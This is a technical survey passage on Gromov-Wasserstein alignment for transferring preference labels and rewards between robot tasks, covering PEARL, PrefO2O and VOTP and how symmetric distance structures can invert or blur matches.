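The score for $u$ over $v$ adds up every case in which $u$'s partner ranks above $v$'s. Trajectory $x_1$ contributes 0.15 × 0.25, $x_2$ contributes 0.05 × 0.20 and $x_3$ contributes 0.05 × 0.15, for a total of 0.055. The score for $v$ over $u$ is 0.0025, so the vote clearly favours $u$.

These scores are small because each column of the coupling adds up to only 1/4, which limits any score to 1/16. The practical algorithm that Zhu and colleagues describe rescales the scores so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, then turns each into a yes or a no at a threshold of 0.5. The rescaling discards information about confidence. If the coupling is nearly uniform, all the scores are nearly equal, but rescaling makes their tiny differences look decisive.

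The threshold can also produce contradictory labels. If $u$ and $v$ have identical columns, the score for $u$ over $v$ equals the score for $v$ over $u$, so both fall on the same side of 0.5. Either each trajectory is labelled better than the other, or neither is. Labelling each pair in only one order would hide the contradiction, but the label would still be arbitrary.

The last step trains the reward model on the transferred labels. Some of these labels are wrong, so the model predicts a normal distribution for each reward instead of a single number. The variance represents the model's uncertainty and is meant to keep the model from fitting wrong labels too closely.

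### What PEARL achieved in 2024

Liu and colleagues checked the transferred labels against scripted ones. Accuracy ranged from 63.2% to 87.0% across the task pairs in their main results and averaged 74.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Policies trained on the transferred labels succeeded in 78.1% of attempts on average, compared with 83.8% for policies trained on scripted labels from the target task.

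A quarter of the labels can be wrong while success falls by less than six percentage points, and the Bradley-Terry model partly explains why. Suppose one trajectory is always better than another, and random errors reverse a quarter of the labels. The model then learns that people prefer the better trajectory 75% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$ in total reward. This understates the true difference but keeps the order right, and the order matters most for the policy. With enough labels, random errors cancel as long as accuracy is above 50%, but errors that always favour the same kind of bad behaviour do not. A method's average accuracy doesn't show which kind of error it makes.

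The success rates also depend on how the target data were collected. A learner gathered these trajectories using 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels from the target task. PEARL's reward model never used those labels, but they shaped the behaviour that an offline algorithm had to select from and improve. A laboratory with a new task would have no such labels and probably much worse data. The experiments are therefore good evidence that labels can transfer between recorded datasets, but weaker evidence that a robot can learn a new task without any supervision on that task.

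Accuracy also fell as tasks became less alike. Liu and colleagues report correlations of −0.43 and −0.67 between accuracy and the distance between tasks. These correlations are moderate, so distance only roughly predicts whether a transfer will work for a particular pair of tasks. Performance dropped on locomotion tasks, where the robot walks or runs instead of handling objects.

### A perfect match that reverses every label

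PEARL computes the coupling without using the preference labels. If every source label were reversed, the coupling would stay the same, and every unambiguous transferred label would be reversed too. The method's accuracy therefore depends on good behaviour occupying the same place in the pattern of distances in both tasks.

A small example shows how this can fail. The source has two good trajectories, 1 apart, and two bad ones, 3 apart. Every good trajectory is 5 away from every bad one. The target is the same, except that its good trajectories are 3 apart and its bad ones 1 apart. Each trajectory has weight 1/4.

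The right match sends good trajectories to good ones and bad to bad. It pairs the source distance 1 with the target distance 3, and the source distance 3 with the target distance 1, so both squared differences are 4. The distances between the groups agree. Each pair counts in both orders with weight 1/16, so the cost is 2 × (4 + 4)/16 = 1. The inverted match sends good source trajectories to bad target ones and vice versa. All the distances then agree, so the cost is 0.

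Four trajectories on each side give 24 one-to-one matches. Four are inverted and have an objective value of 0, four are right and have a value of 1, and the other 16 mix the groups and have a value of 5. Points in three dimensions can have these distances, so the result isn't an artefact of an odd choice of distance. A better solver wouldn't help, because the inverted match minimises the objective. The entropic solver also moves towards the inverted match from the uniform start, because the mean distances that guide its first step are 2.75 for the good source trajectories and the bad target ones, and 3.25 for the other four.

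If the match is inverted, all four comparisons between a good and a bad target trajectory get the wrong label, and the reward model learns to reward failure. Moving the groups further apart doesn't change which match is chosen, because the correct and inverted matches both preserve the distances between the groups. The choice depends only on the spread within each group.

This could easily happen with real robots. In one task, the successful runs may all follow the same path to a drawer handle while the failures scatter. In another, the successes may take many routes while the failures all stall near the start. Labels would transfer well between two tasks of the same kind but would be inverted between tasks of different kinds. PEARL's lowest accuracy in its main results was 63.2%, so none of those transfers was inverted overall, but some of the individual couplings could have been. If every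 coupling were either completely right or completely inverted, a mean accuracy of 75% would mean that a quarter of them were inverted.

### Matching comparisons instead of trajectories

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the GW coupling but applies it to comparisons between two trajectories. A neural network trained on the source labels determines the position of each comparison. The idea is that people may prefer direct, efficient movements in many tasks, even though the movements look different. Training is offline-to-online ("O2O"), so the networks first learn from recorded source data, and the robot then practises in the target task, also without human labels.

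The offline stage trains four parts together:

1. A trajectory encoder turns each trajectory into a vector $z$ of fixed length. A small adapter network for each task converts its states and actions to a common size, and the remaining layers are shared. The encoder averages over the time steps, so trajectories of different lengths are comparable.
2. For a comparison of trajectories A and B, the method computes the difference vector $\Delta z = z_A - z_B$. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, maps this to a preference vector $e$. Extra terms in the training loss keep the preference vectors close to a standard normal distribution and give every source task a similar mean and spread.
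3. A label head, a small classifier on top of $e$, predicts which trajectory the person preferred. This prevents the autoencoder from discarding the information that matters for the labels.
4. A reward model learns from the source comparisons and later gives the target task a head start.

In the online stage, the robot acts with its current policy, and the method forms pairs of the resulting trajectories. It encodes each pair as a preference vector and computes a GW coupling between the source vectors and a batch of target vectors. Each target pair then takes a vote over the source pairs matched to it. If $Y_{ic}$ is 1 when source pair $i$ has label $c$, and 0 otherwise, label $c$ gets the share

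$$\bar p_{jc} = \frac{\sum_i \Gamma_{ij}\,Y_{ic}}{\sum_i \Gamma_{ij}}.$$

The possible labels are "A is better," "B is better," and "equally good." The method chooses the label with the largest share. This rule is simpler than PEARL's because a source comparison transfers its label directly, without a pair-matching matrix.

PrefO2O also keeps the confidence that PEARL's threshold discards. Each transferred label enters the Bradley-Terry loss with the weight

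$$w_j = \max_c \bar p_{jc}\,\cdot\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{D_j}{\bar D}\right),$$

where $D_j$ is the autoencoder's error in reconstructing the target pair's difference vector, and $\bar D$ is its mean error on source pairs. Suppose a target pair gets 70% of its weight from source pairs in which A was better. With an average reconstruction error, its label has weight 0.7 × 0.37 = 0.26. If the error is twice the average, the weight falls to 0.09. A comparison unlike anything in the source data therefore has little influence on the reward.

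A sampling schedule serves the same purpose. At the start of training, 80% of each batch consists of pairs that the autoencoder reconstructs well. This share falls during training so that the reward model gradually learns from less familiar behaviour.

### Reversing the order of a pair

Using difference vectors can also cause inverted labels. Swapping the two trajectories in a pair changes $\Delta z$ to $-\Delta z$ and the label from "A is better" to "B is better". Negating every vector preserves all the distances between them. If the set of source vectors looks much the same after negation, the right match and one that reverses every label therefore have nearly the same GW objective value.

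When the order within each pair is random, a comparison is as likely to appear as $\Delta z$ as $-\Delta z$, so the set of preference vectors should look much the same after every vector is negated. For example, let the source preference vectors be the numbers −2, −1, 1 and 2, where a positive number means that A was better, and let the target vectors be the same four numbers. Matching each number to itself gives the right labels with a Gromov-Wasserstein cost of 0, but matching each number to its negative has the same cost and gets all four labels wrong.

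When the entropic solver starts from a uniform coupling, its first pass can only match large vectors with large ones, because 2 and −2 have the same mean distance to the set, as do 1 and −1. Each target pair then gets equal weight from a source pair and its negative, which have opposite labels, so the vote is a tie. Later passes preserve the tie, apart from rounding errors. Real data are never exactly symmetric, so one match will win, but it may do so because of an accident of sampling.

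Several parts of PrefO2O might be expected to prevent a reversal:

- The label head separates the two labels, but only during offline training. A clear separation even makes the problem worse in one respect, because two well-separated groups are easy to match in the wrong order.
- The first factor in the confidence weight measures whether the votes agree. Under a complete reversal they can agree perfectly, so the wrong labels get full weight. The reconstruction error doesn't depend on the coupling at all.
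- The pretrained reward model has its own opinion about which target trajectory is better. It could expose a reversal, but the method as described does not compare its ranking with the transferred labels. It trains the reward model on them.
- Source and target vectors come from the same frozen autoencoder, so $e$ and $-e$ are different points in a common space. An ordinary ground cost would distinguish them immediately, but the GW objective doesn't use one.

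When the target robot has a different body, the shared space may not help at first. The adapter that handles the new number of state and action variables starts with random weights, so better behaviour in the target may not lie in the same direction in the shared space as better behaviour in the source. The transferred labels also train the encoder, so if they are reversed early on, training could reinforce the reversal.

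Wang and colleagues don't discuss this symmetry. Their labels evidently weren't reversed most of the time, because they report high accuracy, and in a case study the strongest matches of each target pair had the same label as the pair. The autoencoder isn't an exactly odd function, so $-\Delta z$ need not produce $-e$, and an uneven mix of labels would also break the symmetry. Either could have been enough in practice, but both are incidental, and the GW objective itself doesn't prevent the labels from being reversed.

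### PrefO2O's results

Wang and colleagues used five tasks from Meta-World and two from Robosuite, which both simulate robot arms, as well as a simulated two-legged walker. They collected 100 human comparisons for each source task. Most target tasks had three source tasks, so 300 human comparisons replaced all labelling in the target task. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

PrefO2O learned faster and reached better results than the other transfer methods on every task. It also matched or exceeded both a learner with scripted labels from the target task and one with the true reward. The second result is surprising, because no label can contain more information than the reward itself. Wang and colleagues attribute it to a head start, since PrefO2O begins with a trained encoder and reward model while the learner with the true reward begins from nothing. That is plausible, but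 it means the learning curves reflect both the head start and the quality of the labels, so good performance does not by itself show that the coupling produced good labels.

They therefore also measured the accuracy of the labels against a scripted teacher. PrefO2O had the highest accuracy on all three benchmarks. This measure isn't ideal for labels that come from people. If annotators consistently preferred smooth movements but the true reward ignores smoothness, a correctly transferred preference can count as an error.

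The difference from PEARL was largest when the source and target robots had different bodies. Moving from Meta-World to Robosuite or back lowered PrefO2O by 5 to 15 percentage points. The label accuracy of PEARL collapsed, as did that of RL-VLM-F, which asks a vision-language model to compare images of the robot's behaviour. (The model was GPT-4o, from 2024, so the result says little about what current models could do.)

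Explaining PEARL's collapse requires care because papers disagree about how closely the two tasks must match. Wang and colleagues state that both tasks must have the same number of state and action variables, and Luu and colleagues say the state and action spaces must be identical. Liu and colleagues, who proposed PEARL, require only a shared action space and allow the number of state variables to differ, and Zhu and colleagues read the method the same way. The GW objective itself does not require either the state spaces or the action spaces to match.

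Wang and colleagues padded the shorter vectors with zeros to run PEARL across bodies. This padding makes distances between a pendulum and a cartpole arbitrary, as the first section showed, but it leaves distances within a single task unchanged. For example, the points (1, 2) and (4, 6) are 5 apart, and they remain 5 apart when padded to (1, 2, 0) and (4, 6, 0). The GW objective uses only distances within each task, so the zeros neither helped PEARL nor caused its failure.

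Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the change in state and action variables, which leaves "no stable basis for alignment". The problem is probably that distances between trajectories no longer correspond across the tasks, since a change of coordinates that preserved the distances wouldn't cause the collapse. For example, one simulator may record the positions of several objects, and another may record joint velocities on a much larger scale. Pairs of trajectories that differ in the same way to a human observer may then be close together in one task and far apart in the other. A different overall scale also changes how strongly the entropic term blurs the coupling.

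The size of the collapse is puzzling too. Wang and colleagues describe the accuracies as falling to a small fraction of their level with matching bodies. Random choices between two options are right half the time, so accuracy far below 50% could mean that most labels were reversed, in which case flipping them would give good labels. A method that often predicts ties could also score this low, because the scripted teacher rarely compares two segments with exactly equal rewards. Blurred couplings, reversed labels and false ties need different fixes, and we can't tell from the reported collapse which of them caused it.

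*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) suggests that preferences can transfer between robots with different bodies. It infers rewards from similarity to preferred behaviour, without a GW coupling. It reports using preferences from a robot with a simpler body to train a walker with a larger state and action space. The resulting policy was only slightly worse than one based on the walker's own preference data. This is one transfer between two locomotion tasks, so it shows that such a transfer is possible but not that it is common.

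### Which parts of PrefO2O matter

Wang and colleagues removed six parts of the method in turn. Removing the latent space, so that GW was applied to raw trajectories, was the most consistently harmful change, slowing learning, lowering the final result and making the runs more variable. Removing only the autoencoder, or training the parts separately, had similar but smaller effects. Without the pretrained reward model, the robot learned more slowly at first but often caught up later.

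The safeguards against unfamiliar pairs made little difference on the easier tasks. They mattered more for stacking cubes and for the walker, where the source tasks were standing and running and the target was walking. In both cases, the source comparisons covered the decisive behaviour poorly, so more of the target pairs were unfamiliar.

None of the six tests isolates the effect of the GW coupling. The label head could classify target pairs directly, or ordinary optimal transport could match the vectors by their positions in the shared space. Either method would be simpler and less affected by the symmetry described above, but the tests don't compare the GW coupling with them. The results support learning a common representation of preferences, but they don't show that matching internal distances within it is better than using it directly.

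The tests with a single source task are further evidence that the representation matters. Using several sources generally worked best, but many single sources came close, and the choice of source mattered. The vectors also had an interpretable direction from "B is better" to "A is better", which was associated with faster progress towards the object, a straighter path and, more weakly, smoother motion. These trends persisted across robot bodies.

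On a physical arm, policies from PrefO2O stacked cubes in 7 of 10 trials and completed a pick-and-place task in 6 of 10. Policies from PEARL succeeded in 2 and 1 trials, respectively. Ten trials per task is a small sample, but chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 13 successes in 20 against 3 in 20. However, the trials repeat the same trained policies, so they measure variation between attempts, not between training runs.

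Wang and colleagues assume that the tasks are related. If people judge the new task by a quality that played no role in any source task, such as how gently a robot handles glass, there is no label to transfer. They compute couplings on small batches, which adds random variation. They leave larger collections of source comparisons to future work.

### Labels within one task

VOTP, the method of Luu and colleagues, avoids the problem of incomparable spaces by staying within one task. A person labels ten pairs of video clips, and the method extends these labels to thousands of unlabelled pairs. A pretrained video network maps every clip to a vector in the same space, so ordinary optimal transport with a Euclidean ground cost can match labelled clips with unlabelled ones. Negating the vectors or exchanging good and bad clips would normally change the cost, so the ambiguity in the GW examples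 does not arise.

For unlabelled clips $u$ and $v$, the method computes the score

$$S(u,v) = \sum_{i,k} R_{ik}\,\big(\Gamma_{iu}\Gamma_{kv} - \Gamma_{iv}\Gamma_{ku}\big),$$

where $R_{ik}$ is 1 if people preferred clip $k$, −1 if they preferred clip $i$, and 0 if there is no preference. Exchanging $u$ and $v$ changes the sign of the score and nothing else, so the two orders of a pair can't contradict each other as they can in PEARL.

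In the main experiments, each coupling connects the 20 labelled clips to two unlabelled ones. The score, divided by its largest possible value, is then the average share of weight that the preferred clips send to $v$ minus the average share that the rejected clips send to $v$. If the preferred clips send 70% of their weight to $v$ and the rejected ones 30%, the score is 0.4 and the label favours $v$. The method discards pairs whose score is too close to zero, and a higher threshold gives fewer but more accurate labels. Luu and colleagues used thresholds of 0.15 or 0.2 for locomotion and 0.35 to 0.45 for robot arms, so the method would keep the pair in this example at most of these thresholds but not at the strictest.

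The following average scores compare learning from the ten labels alone, from VOTP's labels, from scripted labels for all the pairs, and from the true reward:

| | Ten labels | VOTP | Scripted labels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (normalised score) | 65.3 | 92.8 | 92.4 | 93.6 |
| Robot arm (success rate, %) | 31.0 | 67.6 | 80.1 | 71.0 |

On locomotion, the labels from VOTP were as useful as scripted ones. On the robot-arm tasks, they more than doubled the success rate but remained 12.5 points behind scripted labels. Luu and colleagues tried simpler rules, such as copying the label of the most similar labelled pair or averaging labels by similarity. These did worse, which supports using a coupling rather than relying on the video network alone. On a physical arm, VOTP lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts and opened a drawer in 7 of 10. Learning from the few human labels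 alone succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts on each task.

VOTP still needs someone to label a few pairs for every new task, and any bias in the video network can pass into the reward. But a person can make ten comparisons in a few minutes, and these show which behaviour in the target task is better, which trajectory distances do not.

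## Symmetric matches: when several alignments fit equally well

The GW objective has the same value for any two matches that preserve every distance. This is why GWIL's walker could run backwards and why PrefO2O's comparisons could match their own negatives. These ties come from self-isometries, which are one-to-one maps from a space onto itself that preserve all distances and weights. Every space has at least one, the identity. Three equally weighted points at 0, 1.5 and 3 on a line have a second, the reversal, which swaps 0 and 3.

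### One perfect match for every self-isometry

Suppose the two settings are finite and isometric, and let $\varphi$ be a zero-cost match. If $\sigma$ is a weight-preserving self-isometry of the source, then $\varphi \circ \sigma$ preserves all distances and weights, so it is also a zero-cost match. Different choices of $\sigma$ give different matches because $\varphi$ is injective. Conversely, if $\psi$ is any zero-cost match, then $\sigma = \varphi^{-1} \circ \psi$ is a weight-preserving self-isometry of the source, and $\psi = \varphi \circ \sigma$. The zero-cost couplings therefore correspond one to one to the weight-preserving self-isometries of the source.

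It follows that the perfect match is unique exactly when the identity is the only self-isometry. Rioux, Marks and colleagues (2026) also prove this in *Discrete Gromov-Wasserstein Duality*. Their version covers dissimilarities that are not true distances, as long as no two points have the same dissimilarities to all the others. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for continuous distributions on smooth, curved spaces in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*.

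The number of perfect matches can be large. There are 8 for the corners of a square, $2n$ for $n$ evenly spaced points on a circle, and $n!$ for $n$ points that are all equally far from each other.

The GW distance remains well defined in all these cases. For two finite spaces with unknown weights, Rioux and colleagues show that the expected error of an estimate from $n$ samples shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, with or without symmetries. More data can therefore establish that two settings have the same shape, but not which perfect match is intended.

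### Two solvers on one symmetric example

Suppose the source and the target each have points at 0, 1.5 and 3, with weight 1/3 on each point. The identity and the reversal both have cost 0. The other four one-to-one matches send the middle point to an end, so each pairs one distance of 3 with 1.5 and one distance of 1.5 with 3, and has cost 1.

The average of the two perfect matches sends the middle point to the middle and splits each end equally between the two ends. Splitting points adds to the cost, as in the earlier mixture of two matches. Each setting has two split ends, and each of these four points adds $2 \times 3^2 \times \tfrac16 \times \tfrac16 = \tfrac12$, so the average costs 2, more than any one-to-one match. The uniform table, with 1/9 in every cell, costs 22/9, or about 2.44.

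Most solvers start from the uniform table, and their first cost table is:

| | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 3 |

The columns for 0 and 3 are identical. In the entropic solver, identical columns in the cost table produce identical columns in the next coupling. These produce identical columns in the next cost table, because the two ends have the same set of distances to the rest of the target. The solver can therefore match the middle to the middle, but it can never distinguish one end from the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first pass sends 99% of the middle point's weight to the target's middle, and after four passes the coupling is within one part in a million of the average of the two perfect matches.

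The average is an unstable fixed point of the solver. If the table deviates very slightly from the average towards the identity, each pass at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ multiplies the deviation by about 60. Rounding errors in the seventeenth decimal place would need about ten passes to become visible, so a solver that stops when the table no longer changes will usually stop at the average before then.

Conditional gradient uses the same cost table but solves the transport problem exactly. The identity and the reversal tie with a total of 7/3, compared with 5/2 for the other four one-to-one matches. A transport solver that returns corners of the set of couplings returns one of the two, depending on how it breaks ties and on the order of the points in the data. A full step to that match then brings the cost to 0, and conditional gradient stops.

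One solver returns a blurred match, and the other returns a sharp match that is right half the time if the tie-break is unrelated to the task. The blurred match also distorts GWIL's reward. An agent that copies the expert perfectly gets −1 at each end and 0 in the middle, for a total of −2. If it moves through 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the total rises to −5/3. The blurred match therefore rewards an agent for moving only two thirds as far as the expert, because a point with two distant partners fits best when those partners move closer together. Under either sharp match, the perfect copy gets 0 and the shortened path gets −1/3.

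### How symmetry persists through a solver

*Gromov–Wasserstein Problem with Cyclic Symmetry* (Takeda and Akagi, CVPR 2025) uses the persistence of symmetry to save computation. A set of points has cyclic symmetry of order $K$ if it consists of $K$ equal blocks, like the petals of a flower, and moving every point to the next block changes no distance or weight. A mirror-symmetric shape with no points on its axis has $K = 2$. A coupling between two such sets has the same symmetry if shifting the source and target together by one block leaves the table unchanged.

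Takeda and Akagi prove that if the current coupling has this symmetry, so does the cost table, and the transport step has at least one optimal solution with the same symmetry. The entropic step has only one solution, so the next coupling must be symmetric. The exact transport step may have several tied solutions, some not symmetric, so conditional gradient keeps the symmetry only if it selects a symmetric one. Their algorithms always select a symmetric solution, so they need to compute only one block of each table.

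This kind of symmetry alone does not blur a match. On two identical squares, the identity match stays the same when both squares turn by 90 degrees together. The uniform table has a stronger symmetry: it stays the same even when only one square turns. The entropic solver also preserves this stronger symmetry, so the two columns in the three-point example never separate.

Starting the solver from a different coupling does not help if $\varepsilon$ is so large that the regularised problem has only one solution. *Entropic Gromov-Wasserstein Distances* (2023) points out that symmetries of the two distributions then leave that solution unchanged, even when they act on one side only. Houry and colleagues use the same argument for a rotation-symmetric case in which only the uninformative coupling is unchanged by the symmetry. With a smaller $\varepsilon$ there can be several solutions, and a solver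 can reach a sharp one. *A Unified Dual Method for Matching Problems* (2026) includes an example in which a new solver starts from a symmetric coupling, breaks the symmetry and reaches one of several global minima. This removes the blur, but which minimum the solver reaches is still arbitrary.

Takeda and Akagi first tested exact symmetry, on 100 random pairs of sets with 2,000 points each and ten-fold rotational symmetry. Restricting conditional gradient to symmetric couplings cut its average time from 16.8 to 0.64 seconds, with the same average cost. The restriction cut the entropic solver's time from 6.7 to 0.9 seconds, again at the same cost. They also ran each algorithm from 50 random starts on five pairs of sets with two-fold symmetry, and the restriction did not lead to worse costs.

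They then tested approximately symmetric objects, using outlines of bones, glasses, butterflies and bells, and three-dimensional models of planes, bags, bottles and chairs. They shifted the points slightly beforehand to make each object exactly mirror-symmetric. On both collections, the restricted solvers separated the classes better than the ordinary ones. Shifting the points made almost no difference to ordinary conditional gradient on the outlines, so the benefit came from the restriction. Takeda and Akagi explain that the ordinary solver often stopped at poor local minima, and the smaller search space contains fewer of them.

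These tests measure costs, running times and classification, but not whether each point received the intended partner, which an imitating agent needs. Restricting the search to couplings with cyclic symmetry can also exclude every globally optimal coupling, as Takeda and Akagi show with an example. Their method requires $K$ in advance.

### Symmetries that matter and symmetries that don't

Let $R$ be the true reward in the source, and suppose we carry it to the target through a perfect match. Replacing that match by one that differs by a self-isometry $\sigma$ changes nothing if

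$$R(\sigma(x)) = R(x) \quad \text{for every source point } x.$$

The symmetry is then harmless. If the equation fails anywhere, some target point gets a different reward under the two matches, so at most one match can be right. For preference labels, the condition is that people rank $\sigma(x)$ and $\sigma(x')$ in the same order as $x$ and $x'$.

The four inverted matches in the previous section's PEARL example all have cost 0 and differ only in how they pair members within each group. The symmetries that relate them are harmless because all four matches produce the same labels, even though those labels are all wrong. The mirror-image maze in GWIL's first experiment also had only harmless symmetries, if Fickinger and colleagues are right that every policy isometric to an optimal one is also optimal in that maze.

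The same symmetry can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Swapping a two-legged robot's left and right legs makes no difference if the reward is for forward speed, but it makes the robot use the wrong foot if the task is to kick a ball with the right one. A similar problem occurs in matching photographs of objects, where the method in *Gromov Wasserstein Optimal Transport for Semantic Correspondences* (2026), without its symmetry term, matched points on one side of an object to points on the opposite side.

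A blurred coupling has no effect on the transferred reward if the symmetry is harmless, because it averages values that are all equal. If the symmetry is harmful, the blur averages different values. Suppose the source reward is −2 at position 0, 0 in the middle and 1 at position 3. The target's rewards then depend on the coupling:

| Target position | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | −2 | 0 | 1 |
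| Reversal | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Average of the two | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Under a sharp match, the agent goes to the end that seems to have reward 1, and its true reward is either 1 or −2. Under the averaged reward, it stays in the middle and gets 0. If both matches are equally likely to be right, the agent gets −0.5 on average under a sharp match, so the blurred match is better. The averaged reward is the expected reward for someone who doesn't know which match is right. This argument applies to rewards or labels carried over from the source. GWIL instead computes its reward from mismatched distances, so the blur leads to the shortened path.

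### Near-symmetries and noise

Data are rarely exactly symmetric unless someone has arranged them to be. Syrota and colleagues prove that, on a fixed space, an arbitrarily small change to the distribution can remove every symmetry, and that a sufficiently small change cannot create one. In their example, data spread evenly over a sphere are symmetric under every rotation and reflection. Adding one small concentration of data leaves only the symmetries that fix its centre, adding a second leaves a single reflection, and adding a third removes that reflection too.

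This is less reassuring than it seems, because engineers often build symmetry in, with mirrored limbs, regular mazes and evenly spaced targets. Some training methods also push learned features towards symmetric distributions. Syrota and colleagues mention losses that spread features evenly over a sphere or towards a standard normal distribution. Both distributions stay the same under any rotation or reflection about their centre. PrefO2O has a loss term that pulls its preference vectors towards a standard normal distribution, so its training favours the kind of symmetry that can reverse the labels.

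The theorem also allows the remaining asymmetry to be arbitrarily weak. In the three-point example, move the middle point to $1.5 + a$ in the source and to $1.5 + b$ in the target. The identity now has cost $4(a-b)^2/9$ and the reversal has cost $4(a+b)^2/9$, so the identity has the lower cost exactly when $a$ and $b$ have the same sign. If both are 0.1, the identity has cost 0 and the reversal has cost 0.018. This gap is very small compared with the cost of matches that misplace the middle point, which is still about 1.

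Suppose we measure the target's middle point with a normally distributed error. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the error gives $b$ the wrong sign 2% of the time, and the reversed match then fits better. This rises to 16% at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 31% at 0.2. Averaging 25 independent measurements reduces a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.04 and the chance of a wrong match to 0.6%. So more data help when the symmetry is only approximate. If $a$ is exactly 0, both matches have cost $4b^2/9$ for any $b$, so no number of measurements can distinguish them.

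During training, the agent's exploration adds to this noise. As in the earlier GWIL example, a small difference in the agent's path can change which match is best, so the match can switch from one episode to the next.

### Restarts and success rates outside robotics

Researchers have measured these failures mostly in shape matching and perception research, where they know the right answer. Ryner, Kronqvist and Karlsson (2023), in *Globally solving the Gromov-Wasserstein problem for point clouds*, built a solver that computes an upper and a lower bound on the best cost and tightens them until they meet. This allowed them to count how many random starts an ordinary local solver needs. They tested points spread evenly over a disc, which has every rotation as a near-symmetry, and allowed at most 1,000 starts per run:

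| Points | Starts needed, mean (range) | Runs that succeeded | Time, local solver | Time, global solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64 (4–205) | 5 of 5 | 4 s | 0.5 s |
| 200 | 129 (59–197) | 5 of 5 | 27 s | 1.6 s |
| 300 | 366 (69–959) | 5 of 5 | 174 s | 3.2 s |
| 400 | 321 (97–781) | 3 of 5 | 322 s | 6 s |

The local solver also benefited from stopping as soon as it reached the known optimum, which a real user would not know. Restarts are therefore a weak guarantee of finding the best alignment for nearly round shapes, even in two dimensions. The global solver is not a general replacement, because it searches a space whose dimension is one more than the product of the two settings' dimensions. This gives 5 dimensions for two flat shapes and 16 for a pendulum with three coordinates and a cartpole with five. For matches between two- and three-dimensional points, restarts were already faster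 than the global solver in every case tested.

Ryner and colleagues also matched images of virus particles, which are nearly round and look almost the same in several orientations. When they matched a particle to itself, the global solver passed through several wrong orientations that fit almost as well as the right one before finding it. A local solver that started at one of these wrong orientations would stay there. Groups based on the global solver's exact distances agreed better with an expert's classification than groups based on the local solver's distances.

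In perception research, the points are colours or objects, and the distances come from people's judgements of how different they look. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, compared judgements of 93 colours by 426 people with typical colour vision and by two language models. They ran the alignment 500 times with different starts and values of $\varepsilon$, kept the run with the lowest GW distance, and counted how many colours it matched to themselves (guessing would get about 1% right). They did the same for LAB, a standard colour space designed to reflect human vision.

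| Compared with human judgements | Correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |

Distances that correlate at 0.71 can therefore lead to a match that is almost entirely wrong. GPT-3.5 has a lower correlation than LAB, but its errors are milder because most of its colours were matched to similar ones. The LAB match put little weight even on colours close to the right ones. Kawakita and colleagues do not attribute the failure to symmetry, and their results do not show whether the LAB match was a near-symmetry or some other low-cost match.

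Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, separate solver failures from failures caused by symmetry by increasing the number of restarts from 5 to 320 on three sets of colours. On people's judgements of nine colours, the share of runs that recovered the whole match rose from 62% to 100%, so the early failures came from too little search. On 93 colours, the average distance between a colour's recovered partner and the right one fell from 0.155 to 0.052. On nine simulated hues evenly spaced around a ring, that distance hardly changed, from 0.638 to 0.623.

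The ring has 18 self-isometries, nine rotations and nine reflections. Choosing one of the 18 at random would give an average displacement of 0.64 of the ring's diameter, almost exactly what Xu and Kanan found. In all 300 repetitions, the solver returned one of these 18 matches with an objective value of 0, which is the global optimum, so further search could not help.

On the 93 colours, no run recovered the whole match exactly, because every run swapped at least one pair of almost identical colours. Such swaps are near-symmetries too, but they are harmless for most purposes. Xu and Kanan therefore argue against measuring ambiguity by the lowest cost of any wrong match, which makes the 93 colours (0.0025) look more ambiguous than the published set of nine hues (0.079). They instead use the lowest cost among matches that send at least half the points more than a quarter of the set's diameter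 away from their right partners. By this measure, the 93 colours score 0.33 and the nine hues score 0 if the true distances are those of a hue ring.

They also tested whether symmetry causes failures when matching neural network representations. They took 93 representations from the layers of 12 vision models, split each one's units into two halves, and matched the colours between the halves. With the nine evenly spaced hues, 75.3% of the matches were catastrophic, meaning that at least half the colours were matched far from their correct partners. The figure was 2.2% with nine colours chosen to avoid symmetry and 15.1% with nine random colours. The models, solver and number of colours stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the regular spacing caused most of the failures. None of the learned representations was exactly symmetric, so near-symmetry can be enough to cause failures.

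### Diagnosing a tie

Keeping only the lowest-cost result of many runs hides ties, because if two different matches have almost the same cost, the procedure returns only one. The runs may differ in their random starting tables, as in *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025), or in their values of $\varepsilon$, as in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025).

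To diagnose a tie, we need to keep all the results and compare the matches as well as their costs. The starts must be random, because a deterministic solver that begins from the uniform table every time will also break the tie in the same way every time. Shuffling the order of the points before each run is a further check on the tie-break. If a solver reaches two tied matches equally often, the chance that ten starts all return the same one is 1 in 512. The comparison can have four outcomes:

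| Result of many random starts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Many runs reach the lowest cost, all with the same match | The distances probably determine the match |
| Several matches have nearly the lowest cost, and each point's partners are close together | Near-duplicates, usually harmless |
| Several matches have nearly the lowest cost, and some points' partners are far apart | A symmetry or near-symmetry |
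| Only one or two runs reach the lowest cost | Too few starts |

For preference transfer, we can compute the labels from each of the tied matches. The choice of match doesn't matter if the labels agree, but any labels that differ are only as reliable as the tie-break. This check doesn't work for GWIL's reward, because each tied match gives a high reward to its own version of the behaviour, so someone has to watch what the agent learns.

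For a near-symmetry, we also need to know whether the gap in cost is larger than the noise. We can check this without solving the problem again: hold the competing matches fixed, recompute their costs on other demonstrations or on slightly perturbed distances, and count how often their order changes. In the three-point example with a measurement error of 0.2, the order would change in almost a third of the trials.

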